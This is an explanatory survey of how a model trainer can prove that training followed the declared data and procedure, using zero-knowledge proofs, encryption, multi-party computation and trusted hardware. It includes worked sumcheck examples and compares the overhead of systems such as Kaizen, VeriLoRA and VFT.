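# Verifying deep learning training with zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and trusted hardware

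## What does it mean to verify that a model was trained as claimed?

Verifiable training is the study of how the party that trains a machine-learning model, the trainer, can give outsiders evidence of training integrity. A model has training integrity if it came from the declared procedure, data and starting point. Researchers have proposed four families of tools for providing this evidence: zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation and trusted hardware. Their inventors were trying to solve different problems, and the tools are hard to compare partly because they do not all provide the same guarantee.

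Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a typical case. An education start-up wants to fine-tune (train further) a 70-billion-parameter language model on its own teaching material. It lacks the hardware, so it pays another company to do the training and receives a file of weights. That company could have mixed in documents that spread misinformation, planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only certain prompts trigger), or stopped early and kept the money it saved on computing. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, list subtler ways to save on computing: dropping some of the small slices of data that make up each batch, reusing stale updates, or calculating at a lower numerical precision than the contract states. A customer who fine-tunes a proprietary model is in an even worse position because the provider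 keeps the weights, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out.

Testing the returned model catches only crude cheating. Su and colleagues built an attack that changed the model's answers on chosen inputs while barely changing its overall benchmark scores. An untrusted trainer can also plant backdoors that no efficient test of the finished model will find, according to a theoretical result cited by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *SoK*, their survey of verifiable federated learning (training in which several parties build one model and each keeps its data local).

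The other obvious check is to repeat the training. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why this usually fails. First, the data may be private, as when several banks train a money-laundering detector for a government that isn't allowed to see their customers' transactions. Second, moving the data and redoing the work is too expensive. This rules out the check for the start-up, which hired a trainer to avoid that work. Even a verifier with the data and the budget would face another problem, caused by how the chips do arithmetic.

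### The claim in symbols

Training is a loop. In each training step the computer runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), works out how the error would change with each weight (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights accordingly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, B_t, h_t, r_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the state of the model after $t$ steps, and $B_t$ is the batch of data for the next step. The settings $h_t$ include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. The seed $r_t$ fixes every random choice, such as the order of the data. $U$ is the update rule, which covers the model's architecture, the measure of error and the optimizer (the method that turns gradients into weight changes). The run starts at $\theta_0$, which may be random numbers or an existing model, and ends after $T$ steps at $\theta_T$, the model the trainer delivers.

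The state $\theta_t$ has to contain more than the weights. Common optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, so two runs with equal weights but different averages will diverge at the next step. Su and colleagues therefore store the optimizer's state in each checkpoint, the saved copy from which a run can resume. Before any work begins, their customer also publishes a full task description that specifies the initial model, the dataset, the training rule, the seeds and data order, the number of steps, and which parameters may change. The trainer is free to choose anything the description leaves out.

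Often the trainer will not want to publish the data or the weights, while the verifier needs to know that nobody can swap them afterwards. A commitment serves both. It is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, name the two properties it needs. It must be hiding, so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that the trainer cannot later open it to different data. With commitments $c_D$, $c_0$ and $c_T$ on the table, the full claim about a run reads as follows:

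> The trainer knows a dataset $D$ and states $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_T$ such that $c_D$, $c_0$ and $c_T$ are commitments to $D$, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_T$; each $B_t$ is the batch that the declared sampling rule draws from $D$; and $\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, B_t, h_t, r_t)$ for every $t$ from $0$ to $T-1$.

*ZKBoost* (2026), a proof system for models built from decision trees, proves a simpler claim of the same form, that the committed model equals the output of the training algorithm on the committed dataset.

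The word "knows" matters because a useful proof system has to establish that the trainer actually holds the data and states in question. The statement that some suitable dataset exists may be true but worthless, because a short fingerprint has fewer possible values than there are datasets, so many datasets share each one. Balan and colleagues illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that maps any input to 256 bits. There are more 257-bit inputs than possible outputs, so two of them must have the same output, but this argument doesn't identify such a pair.

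A verification scheme is complete if an honest trainer can always convince the verifier, and sound if the verifier will accept a false claim only with a stated, very small probability. Soundness often depends on the order of events. In the protocol of Su and colleagues, the trainer commits to its checkpoints before a public source of randomness selects which parts of the training run a committee will examine. A trainer who knew the selection in advance could do those parts properly and fake the rest.

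### Steps, results and properties

The statement above is a trajectory claim because it covers every step from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$. The start-up needs this kind of claim if it worries about skipped batches. It also takes the most work to verify, since the amount to check grows with the length of the run.

An outcome claim concerns only the finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write it as $v = \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(S))$, meaning that the committed model $f_\theta$ scores $v$ on test sequences $S$ under a measure $\mathcal{L}$. The trainer commits to the weights before the verifier picks $S$, so it cannot tune the model to the test. This may be enough for a buyer who cares only about quality. But a good score does not show how the model was produced. The trainer could have used forbidden data, planted a backdoor, or copied someone else's model without doing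 any training. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol does not cover the backward passes.

Regulators and data owners tend to ask instead whether the run had a particular property, such as protecting the privacy of individual records or never using a certain file. The usual example of the first is differential privacy, in which the trainer limits the influence of each record and adds random noise. This bounds what anyone can infer about a single person from the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) observes that the technique provides no evidence that the trainer actually added the noise. To prove that an item was excluded, Rizzini and colleagues sketch a direct method in which the trainer commits to every batch, or every sample, and proves for each one that it does not contain the item.

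The value of a property claim depends on what else the trainer proves. A proof that an item is absent from the committed dataset means little unless the trainer also proves that it trained on that dataset and no other, which is a trajectory claim. Limits on the size of an update are weaker still because, as Rizzini and colleagues note, a dishonest trainer can always make up numbers that satisfy them without doing any training. But if the declared rule $U$ includes the limit and the noise, a proof of every step covers both.

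### Integrity, confidentiality and public verifiability

Training integrity is easy to confuse with confidentiality and public verifiability. Confidentiality concerns who can see the data, the weights and the intermediate results. Public verifiability means that anyone can check the evidence, including people who took no part in the training run.

Integrity, confidentiality and public verifiability can each occur without the others. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model at the company Gensyn and released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every hundred steps and a fingerprint for every step. Anybody with an ordinary graphics card can rerun a step and compare the result with its fingerprint. This gives integrity and public verifiability but no confidentiality. Conversely, a provider can train on encrypted data that it cannot read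 and still do the wrong calculation. Rizzini and colleagues also describe schemes for combining several parties' updates in which participants can check the result, but only with secret values that an authority handed out at the start, so a regulator who arrives later cannot check it.

Set against these three goods, the four families look like this.

- Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond its truth. They join integrity to confidentiality by design, and where the proof needs no dialogue with the verifier, it can be publicly verifiable too.
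- Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. Its purpose is confidentiality, and Peng and colleagues state plainly that on its own it gives the client no means of checking that the provider did the right calculation.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. It too began as a tool for confidentiality, and how far it protects the correctness of the result, or lets an outsider check it, varies from protocol to protocol.
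- Trusted hardware is a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's own software. It aims at confidentiality and integrity together, and it supports outside checks through remote attestation, a signed statement of which code the processor loaded and in what state.

Security claims about any of these depend on how badly the parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious party may deviate in any way. The semi-honest assumption is often a reasonable start for confidentiality. For integrity it is circular, because the verifier wants to establish whether the trainer followed the protocol. Liang and colleagues therefore assume a malicious trainer and a semi-honest verifier. The trainer may lie about anything, while the verifier reports its result truthfully but may try to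 extract the weights. The first thing to check in a paper that claims secure private training is which parties it assumes may be malicious.

### Why two honest runs end with different weights

Suppose the start-up does find a second company willing to repeat the whole run with the same data, order, settings and seed. A difference between the two sets of final weights would not prove fraud, because the weights would differ even if the original trainer had been honest.

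Computers usually train models in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed count of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of addition can change the answer. With four significant decimal digits, adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1001. Srivastava and colleagues give a real example in which 10.02, 13.162813… and 0.2, summed in two different orders and rounded to the common 16-bit format, give 23.390625 and 23.375. The exact total lies almost halfway between two neighbouring values that the format can hold, so a tiny earlier error decides the direction of rounding.

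A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads and then combines the parts. The split depends on the number and size of the GPU's computing units, and on software that selects a different routine for each chip and matrix size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that one device will normally repeat its own result exactly, but two kinds of device may use different routines. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (the same result, bit for bit, on different machines). The "deterministic mode" in common training software provides only determinism. Srivastava and colleagues switched it on, fixed the software version and the seed, and still got different models from three types of NVIDIA GPU.

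Training then magnifies the discrepancy, because each step starts from the result of the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the starting weights leads to a very different final model. Two such models can have about the same overall accuracy but disagree on many individual inputs.

With floating-point numbers on mixed hardware, a training step has many possible honest results, which changes the claim being verified. A verifier can allow some tolerance, but a dishonest trainer can then make changes small enough to fall within it. Su and colleagues measured the honest differences on ten types of GPU to set a tight tolerance. In their tests, attacks passed an older scheme that compares weights, even when it checked every step. Donaghy and colleagues instead forced all machines to use the same order of operations, which made the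 computation considerably slower.

The cryptographic families mostly avoid the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which is arithmetic on scaled integers. With a scale of 65,536, the number 0.1 becomes the integer 6,554 and 0.2 becomes 13,107. Their sum is 19,661 in any order and on any chip, because adding integers involves no rounding. Multiplying them gives 85,903,278, which includes the scale twice, so the computer has to divide by 65,536 and round to get 1,311, or about 0.02. Each such rounding is an extra operation for the cryptography to handle. At this scale, anything smaller than about 0.0000076 also becomes zero, and gradients can easily be that small.

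A proof in fixed-point arithmetic therefore applies only to a fixed-point calculation. Liang and colleagues, for instance, prove the score of an integer copy of the weights. If a trainer runs the real job in floating point, at the full speed of its GPUs, and then proves the integer version, the proof is about a slightly different model. The trainer can avoid this mismatch by training in integers from the start, but this may change the result. Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit integers for much of the calculation in their model. After 400 billion tokens (word fragments), the model's training loss differed by about 0.2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error) from that of a floating-point run with the same recipe.

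### What a flawless proof leaves open

Even a perfectly sound proof of the full trajectory claim, which ties $\theta_T$ to the committed dataset, does not show that the data are what their label says. A folder called "licensed medical records" may contain scraped web pages, and the proof will still verify. Balan and colleagues treat the origin of the raw data as a separate stage with its own tools, such as cameras that sign each photograph. Those signatures stop matching once somebody crops or resizes the picture, so the editing software has to sign the new version and the verifier has to trust that software. Balan and colleagues found no pipeline that fully verifies the cleaning and conversion that turn raw files into a training set.

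Correct training does not guarantee a good model. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit does not remove biases from the model, but does let an auditor be certain which biases may be present. If the declared data contain poisoned documents, a model trained as claimed will learn from them. Similarly, a proof that begins at $\theta_0$ does not show whether $\theta_0$ already contained a backdoor.

A provider that trained the right model may still serve customers a cheaper one, which is why *Trusting What You Cannot See* covers fine-tuning and everyday use together. A proof about one training run also doesn't cover runs that the trainer never declared. Undeclared runs hardly matter to the start-up, but they may be most of the problem for a government that wants to know whether a company has trained a model above some size.

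### Four axes of comparison

The first axis is the time or compute that verification adds. The overhead factor measures this by dividing the time or compute for training with verification by that for the same training without it, so its value depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. Donaghy and colleagues put the factor for their reproducible run at about 5 on six machines, relative to well-optimized ordinary training. On one machine it was 6.8. Both figures leave out the time for fingerprinting the model at every step, which was part of the published run. When that time is included, the measured speeds on six machines give a factor of about 6.7. The verifier's own time or compute is a separate figure, since a method may require a lot of work from the trainer and hardly any from the verifier.

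Building the system also takes person-months of engineering and money for any special hardware. Papers seldom report either. As a rough substitute, Rizzini and colleagues judge how easy each kind of claim is to implement on a scale up to 5, giving a 4 to tying an update to a registered dataset and a 1 to proving correct local training. More concrete signs of the engineering effort are whether engineers must rewrite the model's operations one by one in a special form, and whether they must do it again when the architecture changes.

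Communication is measured in bytes and rounds. A round is one exchange in which a party must wait for the other's message before continuing. Communication time is roughly the number of rounds times the network delay, plus the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A protocol with 1,000 rounds per training step and a network delay of 50 milliseconds would spend 50 seconds of every step waiting, however little data it sent. The amount of data varies widely between methods, even for a single use of a finished model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) puts trusted hardware in the range of kilobytes and multi-party computation between megabytes and gigabytes.

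The last axis is who or what the verifier must trust, which has to be reported as a list of assumptions rather than a number. For zero-knowledge proofs, the list may include only the hardness of certain mathematical problems. For trusted hardware, it includes trust in the manufacturer, and for multi-party computation, the assumption that enough of the participants will not collude. Su and colleagues list six assumptions for their protocol, including that a majority of the committee that repeats parts of the run is honest, and that the trainer cares about money and will not cheat if doing so would lose money. The assumption about the trainer is reasonable for a cloud company with a deposit at stake, but much less so for a state.

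## How does a zero-knowledge proof check every training step, and at what cost?

A zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole trajectory claim, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$, without requiring the verifier to trust the trainer or its hardware. The trainer rewrites each training step as equations between large tables of integers, and the verifier tests the equations at a few random points instead of redoing the calculation. The verifier therefore does little work, but for language models with billions of parameters, the trainer takes roughly a thousand times as long to prove a step as to run it, and possibly more.

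### Tables in a finite field

A proof system calculates in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with every result reduced modulo the prime 101. In that field 60 + 60 is 19, and −3 becomes 98. The trainer converts the weights, the data and all intermediate values to fixed-point integers and writes each matrix as a table of field elements.

Practical systems use far larger primes. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for fine-tuning language models, assumes a field of about $2^{254}$ elements. Numbers in a neural network then stay well below the point where they would wrap round. The trainer has to prove that they stay in this range, since it could otherwise pass off a huge number as a small negative one.

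Cryptographers call the full set of tables for a training step the "witness". It holds the output of every layer, every gradient and every rounding remainder, so it is much larger than the model. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, Liao and colleagues counted about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory allocated in total. The job fit on an 80-gigabyte card only because they processed the model's layers one at a time.

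### Commitments to the tables

The trainer then commits to the tables with a polynomial commitment. This fingerprint fixes the data in each table and also lets the trainer prove values of a polynomial built from that table. The verifier will later need the polynomial's value at a random point. The trainer supplies it with a short proof that it is correct, while the rest of the table stays hidden. Cryptographers call this opening the commitment.

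A classic design, the Pedersen commitment, turns a table with entries $S_0, \dots, S_{d-1}$ into a single value:

$$\mathrm{com} = h^{r}\, g_0^{S_0}\, g_1^{S_1} \cdots g_{d-1}^{S_{d-1}}$$

Here $h$ and the $g_i$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, usually points on an elliptic curve, and $r$ is a random number that hides the table. To open the commitment to a different table, the trainer would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means finding $x$ given $g$ and $g^x$. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this on an ordinary computer when the group is large and well chosen.

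*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early system for neural networks, uses a variant called Hyrax. Hyrax commitments grow with the square root of the table's size, so a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (16.8 million entries) needs on the order of 4,096 group elements. The time to check an opening grows at the same rate. Other systems avoid elliptic curves and hash an encoded copy of the table into a Merkle tree, in which each fingerprint covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole copy.

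### Sumcheck on a 2-by-2 matrix product

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of matrix products, and each entry of a product is a sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm a claimed sum without adding up its terms. Suppose the trainer has committed to these three matrices and claims that $C = AB$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

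Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. For each matrix there is exactly one polynomial that matches the table at those positions and has no powers higher than one in either variable, called the multilinear extension:

$$\tilde A(x,y)=1+2x+y,\quad \tilde B(x,y)=5+2x+y,\quad \tilde C(x,y)=19+24x+3y+4xy$$

For example, $\tilde A(1,0)=3$, the lower-left entry of $A$. These polynomials also have values at positions that don't exist in the table, such as row 3, column 2. If $C$ really is the product, then for every $u$ and $v$

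$$\tilde C(u,v)=\tilde A(u,0)\,\tilde B(0,v)+\tilde A(u,1)\,\tilde B(1,v)$$

The check then runs as follows, with all results modulo 101.

1. The verifier picks $u=3$ and $v=2$ at random. The trainer opens $\tilde C(3,2)=121$, which is 20 in this field. It now has to show that the two terms on the right add up to 20.
2. The trainer replaces the 0 or 1 in those terms with a variable $w$ and sends the polynomial $g(w)=\tilde A(3,w)\,\tilde B(w,2)=(7+w)(7+2w)=49+21w+2w^2$.
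3. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=49+72=121$, which is again 20.
4. The verifier picks $w=5$ at random and works out $g(5)=204$, which is 2.
5. The trainer opens $\tilde A(3,5)=12$ and $\tilde B(5,2)=17$. Their product is 204, or 2, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the trainer had committed to a false $C$ with 51 in the lower-right corner. The opening in the first step would give 26. The values of the true $g$ at 0 and 1 add up to 20, so the trainer would have to send a false polynomial whose values there add up to 26 modulo 101, such as $55+14w+3w^2$. At $w=5$ this polynomial gives 200, which is 99 modulo 101, but the openings of $A$ and $B$ still give 2, so the verifier rejects.

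Two different polynomials of degree two can agree at no more than two points. The false polynomial here agrees with the true one at $w=1$ and $w=6$, so the trainer would have gone undetected with probability 2/101. The trainer would also have gone undetected if the verifier had picked 0 for $u$ or $v$, because the wrong entry would then not have affected $\tilde C(u,v)$. The probability of that is also below 2/101. The soundness error in this 101-element field is therefore under 4/101, or about 4%. In a field of $2^{254}$ elements, the same bound is about $10^{-76}$.

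Larger matrices need more rounds of steps 2 to 4. When each entry of the product is a sum of 4,096 terms, the proof takes twelve rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. In general, a sumcheck with $m$ rounds and polynomials of degree at most $d$ accepts a false sum with probability at most $md/|\mathbb F|$, where $|\mathbb F|$ is the number of elements in the field. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the trainer's work in proving a product grows only with the number of entries in the matrices. By contrast, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Matrix products, which dominate ordinary training, are therefore comparatively easy to prove.

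The polynomial $g$ in the example reveals some information about $A$ and $B$. Zero-knowledge versions of the protocol also hide these messages, and according to Sun and colleagues the overhead is negligible for large tables.

### Lookup arguments for softmax and activations

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that can't be written as short formulas using only addition and multiplication. Activation functions are applied to each number separately. The simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Softmax turns a row of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

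A lookup argument handles such a function $\phi$ with a public table of every valid pair of input and output. The trainer packs each pair into one number, $x+\alpha\,\phi(x)$, where the verifier picks $\alpha$ at random, and then proves that every packed pair in its secret calculation occurs in the table. To do so it counts how often it used each row and commits to the counts. The verifier picks a random $\beta$, and the trainer proves with a sumcheck that

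$$\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\beta+s_i}=\sum_{j}\frac{m_j}{\beta+t_j}$$

The $s_i$ are the trainer's secret values, the $t_j$ are the rows of the table, and $m_j$ is the count for row $j$. Suppose the table has rows 1, 4 and 9, and the secret values are 4, 4 and 9. The counts are then 0, 2 and 1, and both sides equal $2/(\beta+4)+1/(\beta+9)$. If one of the secret values were 5, the left side would contain the term $1/(\beta+5)$, and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of $\beta$.

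The tables have to stay small, so Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 rows and split large inputs. For the activation function SwiGLU, they divide each input by a scale factor, then prove separately that the quotient has the right output, that the quotient and remainder recombine into the input, and that the remainder is in range. For softmax, they first shift each row of scores to eliminate the division. They then write each exponent as five digits and multiply five small exponentials, one for each digit, since $e^{a+b}=e^a e^b$.

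Sun and colleagues earlier handled ReLU by having the trainer commit to every binary digit of each number and prove that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1)=0$, which only 0 and 1 do. One of these digits is the sign, which determines whether ReLU lets the number through in the forward pass and the gradient through in the backward pass. This method is exact, but the committed table has an entry for every digit of every number.

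### What training adds to inference

Most early work on proofs for neural networks dealt with inference, the use of a finished model, which is a single forward pass. A training step also has a backward pass. If a layer calculates $Y=XW$ from inputs $X$ and weights $W$, and $G_Y$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $Y$, the backward pass needs two more matrix products:

$$G_W=X^{\top}G_Y,\qquad G_X=G_Y W^{\top}$$

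In the backward pass, one computation determines how to change the weights, and another carries the gradient back to the previous layer. The trainer has to prove both, along with lookups for the derivative of every activation function.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the work for $G_W$ and the update. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The forward and backward passes still multiply by $W$, so a complete proof must cover those multiplications too.

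Next comes the update. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, which is simple to prove. AdamW, the optimizer whose running averages made checkpoints larger than the weights alone, does more:

$$m'=\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v'=\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$\theta'=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\frac{\eta\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and a prime marks a value after the step. Hats mark the new averages after correction for the early steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the remaining symbols are fixed settings. The square root and division need lookups, and the trainer must commit to both averages at every step. Liao and colleagues prove training steps that use plain gradient descent. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes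 a system, VFT, that covers AdamW.

The proof must also show that the steps form one continuous run. Otherwise, a trainer could combine valid step proofs from several runs and leave out steps it didn't like. Using the same commitment for the state after step $t$ and the state before step $t+1$ prevents this. VFT adds a chain of fingerprints, each calculated from the previous fingerprint, the latest update, the learning rate and a record of the batch.

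The trainer must also prove that each batch comes from the committed dataset. In VFT, the trainer can draw batches from a public random seed, so that anyone can work out which items belong in each batch, or keep the choice secret and prove only that each item is in the dataset, which added 6.4% to the proving time. The protocol of Liao and colleagues lists proofs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but none for drawing the batch, so on its own it does not prove the full trajectory claim.

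### Joining the proofs of many steps

A training run may have hundreds of thousands of steps. Sun and colleagues stack operations from different steps so that the verifier does not have to check a separate proof for each step. The trainer has already committed to the numbers on both sides of every activation function, so the proof need not follow the order of the training. The trainer can treat layer 3 of step 7 and layer 1 of step 2 as two instances of the same operation, stack all the matrices of one shape into a larger table, and prove them with one sumcheck. An 8-layer network trained for 1,024 steps has 8,192 such instances, which add only 13 rounds to the sumcheck. But the trainer must handle all the stacked tables together, which takes memory.

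In a recursive proof of training, the proof for each step also shows that the trainer ran the verifier's checking program on the previous proof and that the program accepted it. By induction, the latest proof covers every step so far. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that works this way. Its proof stays the same size however long the run is, and the trainer need not decide the number of steps in advance. However, the trainer must also express the checking program as equations and prove at every step that it ran correctly.

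VFT proves each training step independently, then folds the proofs together in pairs, repeating until one proof remains. Folding 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. Making those proofs one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours, so folding adds little to the total time. Because the step proofs are independent, a trainer can finish sooner by making them in parallel on more machines.

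None of these methods reduces the total work. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe that proving the whole training process inherently requires the trainer to do work proportional to the number of steps, and they look for a proof about the finished model instead.

### From logistic regression to language models

Systems from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the field reached language models. According to Sun and colleagues, early attempts often replaced ReLU with squaring or another polynomial, which made the proof easier but resulted in an unusual network. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defined such proofs and proved the training of a logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights, on a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes in total.

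The trainer spent close to an hour on a phase that depends on the data but not the model, and under ten minutes on the phase that depends on both. A separate preparatory phase needs no data. The method uses a technique called MPC-in-the-head, in which the trainer simulates a calculation among several imaginary parties and shows the verifier only some of their records. It processes the data as a stream, so memory use does not have to grow with the length of the calculation.

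zkDL reached neural networks in the same year, with an 8-layer network of just over 10 million parameters that learned to classify small images. With 64 images per batch, its GPU program needed less than a second of proving per step. Kaizen followed in 2024 with VGG-11, an image classifier of about the same size, and needed 15 minutes per step for batches of 16. (The first version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* gave 22 minutes, so both figures circulate.)

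The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and Kaizen's figure includes the recursion that keeps the proof at 1.63 megabytes and the checking time at 130 milliseconds, however long the training run is. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that general-purpose recursive proofs would have taken 24 times as long.

zkLoRA, later renamed VeriLoRA, increased the size of the models about a thousandfold. Liao and colleagues proved LoRA steps on six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one A100 data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. For a batch of one text, proving took 122 to 249 seconds and checking took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Making the commitments, which they report separately, took longer, at 156 to 554 seconds. Some of these commitments are to frozen weights, and a trainer can reuse them at every step.

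The overhead compared with ordinary training is less certain. According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA's developers reported a factor of about 1,000. Xia and colleagues' own measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model gave factors of 5,000 for a text of 64 tokens and 11,100 for 2,048 tokens.

The higher figure, a factor of 11,100, is hard to accept as it stands. The longer proof took 253 seconds, so the ordinary step would have taken 23 milliseconds. The forward pass alone needs about 29 trillion operations, which would take an A100 about 90 milliseconds at its rated peak of 312 trillion per second. The baseline therefore cannot be a full step on the whole model. If the proof covers the whole model, the true factor is at most about 1,400, near the original claim. If the proof and baseline both cover only one layer, 11,100 may be right.

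VFT's times are lower, at 16.8 seconds per step for rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds for rank-16 adapters, both at 2,048 tokens. Doubling the length to 4,096 tokens raised the rank-8 time to 40 seconds. The fixed-point arithmetic also raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 2 to 3%.

These numbers need independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned. Their formula for the size of one step's proof includes the trainable parameters and the attention calculation but not the multiplications by frozen weights, which make up most of the arithmetic in a LoRA step. Either the formula is incomplete or the proof does not cover those multiplications. VFT also accepts each updated number within a tolerance, so a dishonest trainer could alter the updates slightly.

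| System | Model and batch | Proving time | Checking time | Size of what the trainer sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features, 262,144 records | About 1 hour plus under 10 minutes for the whole run, after a preparatory phase | About half a minute | Less than the 4 GB dataset |
| Sun and colleagues (zkDL) | 8 layers, 10 million parameters, batch of 64 | Under 1 second per step | Grows with the square root of the stacked data | Commitments grow with the square root of the stacked data |
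| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (Kaizen) | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, batch of 16 | 15 minutes per step | 130 milliseconds for any number of steps | 1.63 MB for any number of steps |
| Liao and colleagues (VeriLoRA) | LoRA on 3 to 13 billion parameters, batch of 1 | 122 to 249 seconds per step, plus commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds per step | Commitments of 136 to 233 MB |
| Akgül and colleagues (VFT) | LoRA, rank 8 or 16, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | Under 200 milliseconds for the run | 4 to 6 MB for the run |

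### Where the proving time goes

If the matrix products are easy to prove, other steps must take up the time. Xia and colleagues ran six proving programs on their own machines and measured how long each type of step took. In VeriLoRA on the 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took the largest share of the time for a 64-token text, 46.7%, but only 26.1% for 2,048 tokens. Lookups took between 27% and 39% across the lengths tested. The share spent recalculating the model in field arithmetic to produce the witness rose from 3.6% to 16%.

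The proving time per token fell from about 0.6 seconds to 0.12 as texts got longer, because longer texts spread a fixed part of the work over more tokens. Opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, since the weights do not depend on the text. Openings for intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

Other programs have different bottlenecks. In zkLLM, which proves a forward pass, producing the witness took 44% of the time for 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues tested Expander on one block of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models), and chained sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the time. In ZKTorch, commitments took 56%.

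This limits how much speeding up any one operation can shorten the whole proof. If VeriLoRA's openings took no time at 2,048 tokens, the whole proof would run only 1.35 times as fast. Xia and colleagues cite a GPU program, Chimera, that speeds up its sumcheck nearly eightfold but the complete proof by a factor of only 1.27 to 1.64. They also tried four software improvements to zkLLM in turn. Some saved time and others added time, and the total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

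All of these operations are slow to prove partly because AI processors are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs based on elliptic curves use numbers of about 256 bits. A GPU has to assemble each of these larger multiplications from many smaller integer operations, usually without the special matrix units that make it fast at training. Newer proof systems with 31-bit to 64-bit fields fit the hardware better, and they usually use hash-based commitments. However, Xia and colleagues found no prover with such commitments that runs a large language model from end to end. They also reviewed twenty hardware accelerators for proofs, and only three came with tests on a machine-learning model or circuit. The models or circuits in those tests were all image networks.

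### Why memory runs out first

Memory is a stricter limit than time, because a proof that doesn't fit in memory can't finish. Proving one LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needed 45 gigabytes by the program's own count and 56 gigabytes by an outside measurement, which is too much for a 40-gigabyte A100. On an 80-gigabyte card of the same design, the proof finished in 327 seconds. The proof for the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 39.9 gigabytes, so it would barely fit on the smaller card.

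Moving data between the card and the rest of the machine took at most 8% of the proving time in Xia and colleagues' measurements. The card's memory capacity was a bigger obstacle than the speed of its connections. Ordinary memory can run out as well. DeepProve, another program for proving inference, used 60 gigabytes for a 64-token text and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, on a model of only 0.27 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it failed in every configuration tested.

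These tests used one text at a time. A trainer can split the work into smaller pieces that fit, as VeriLoRA does with layers, but must then store the intermediate tables and reload them to open the commitments.

### What the trainer sends and what the verifier assumes

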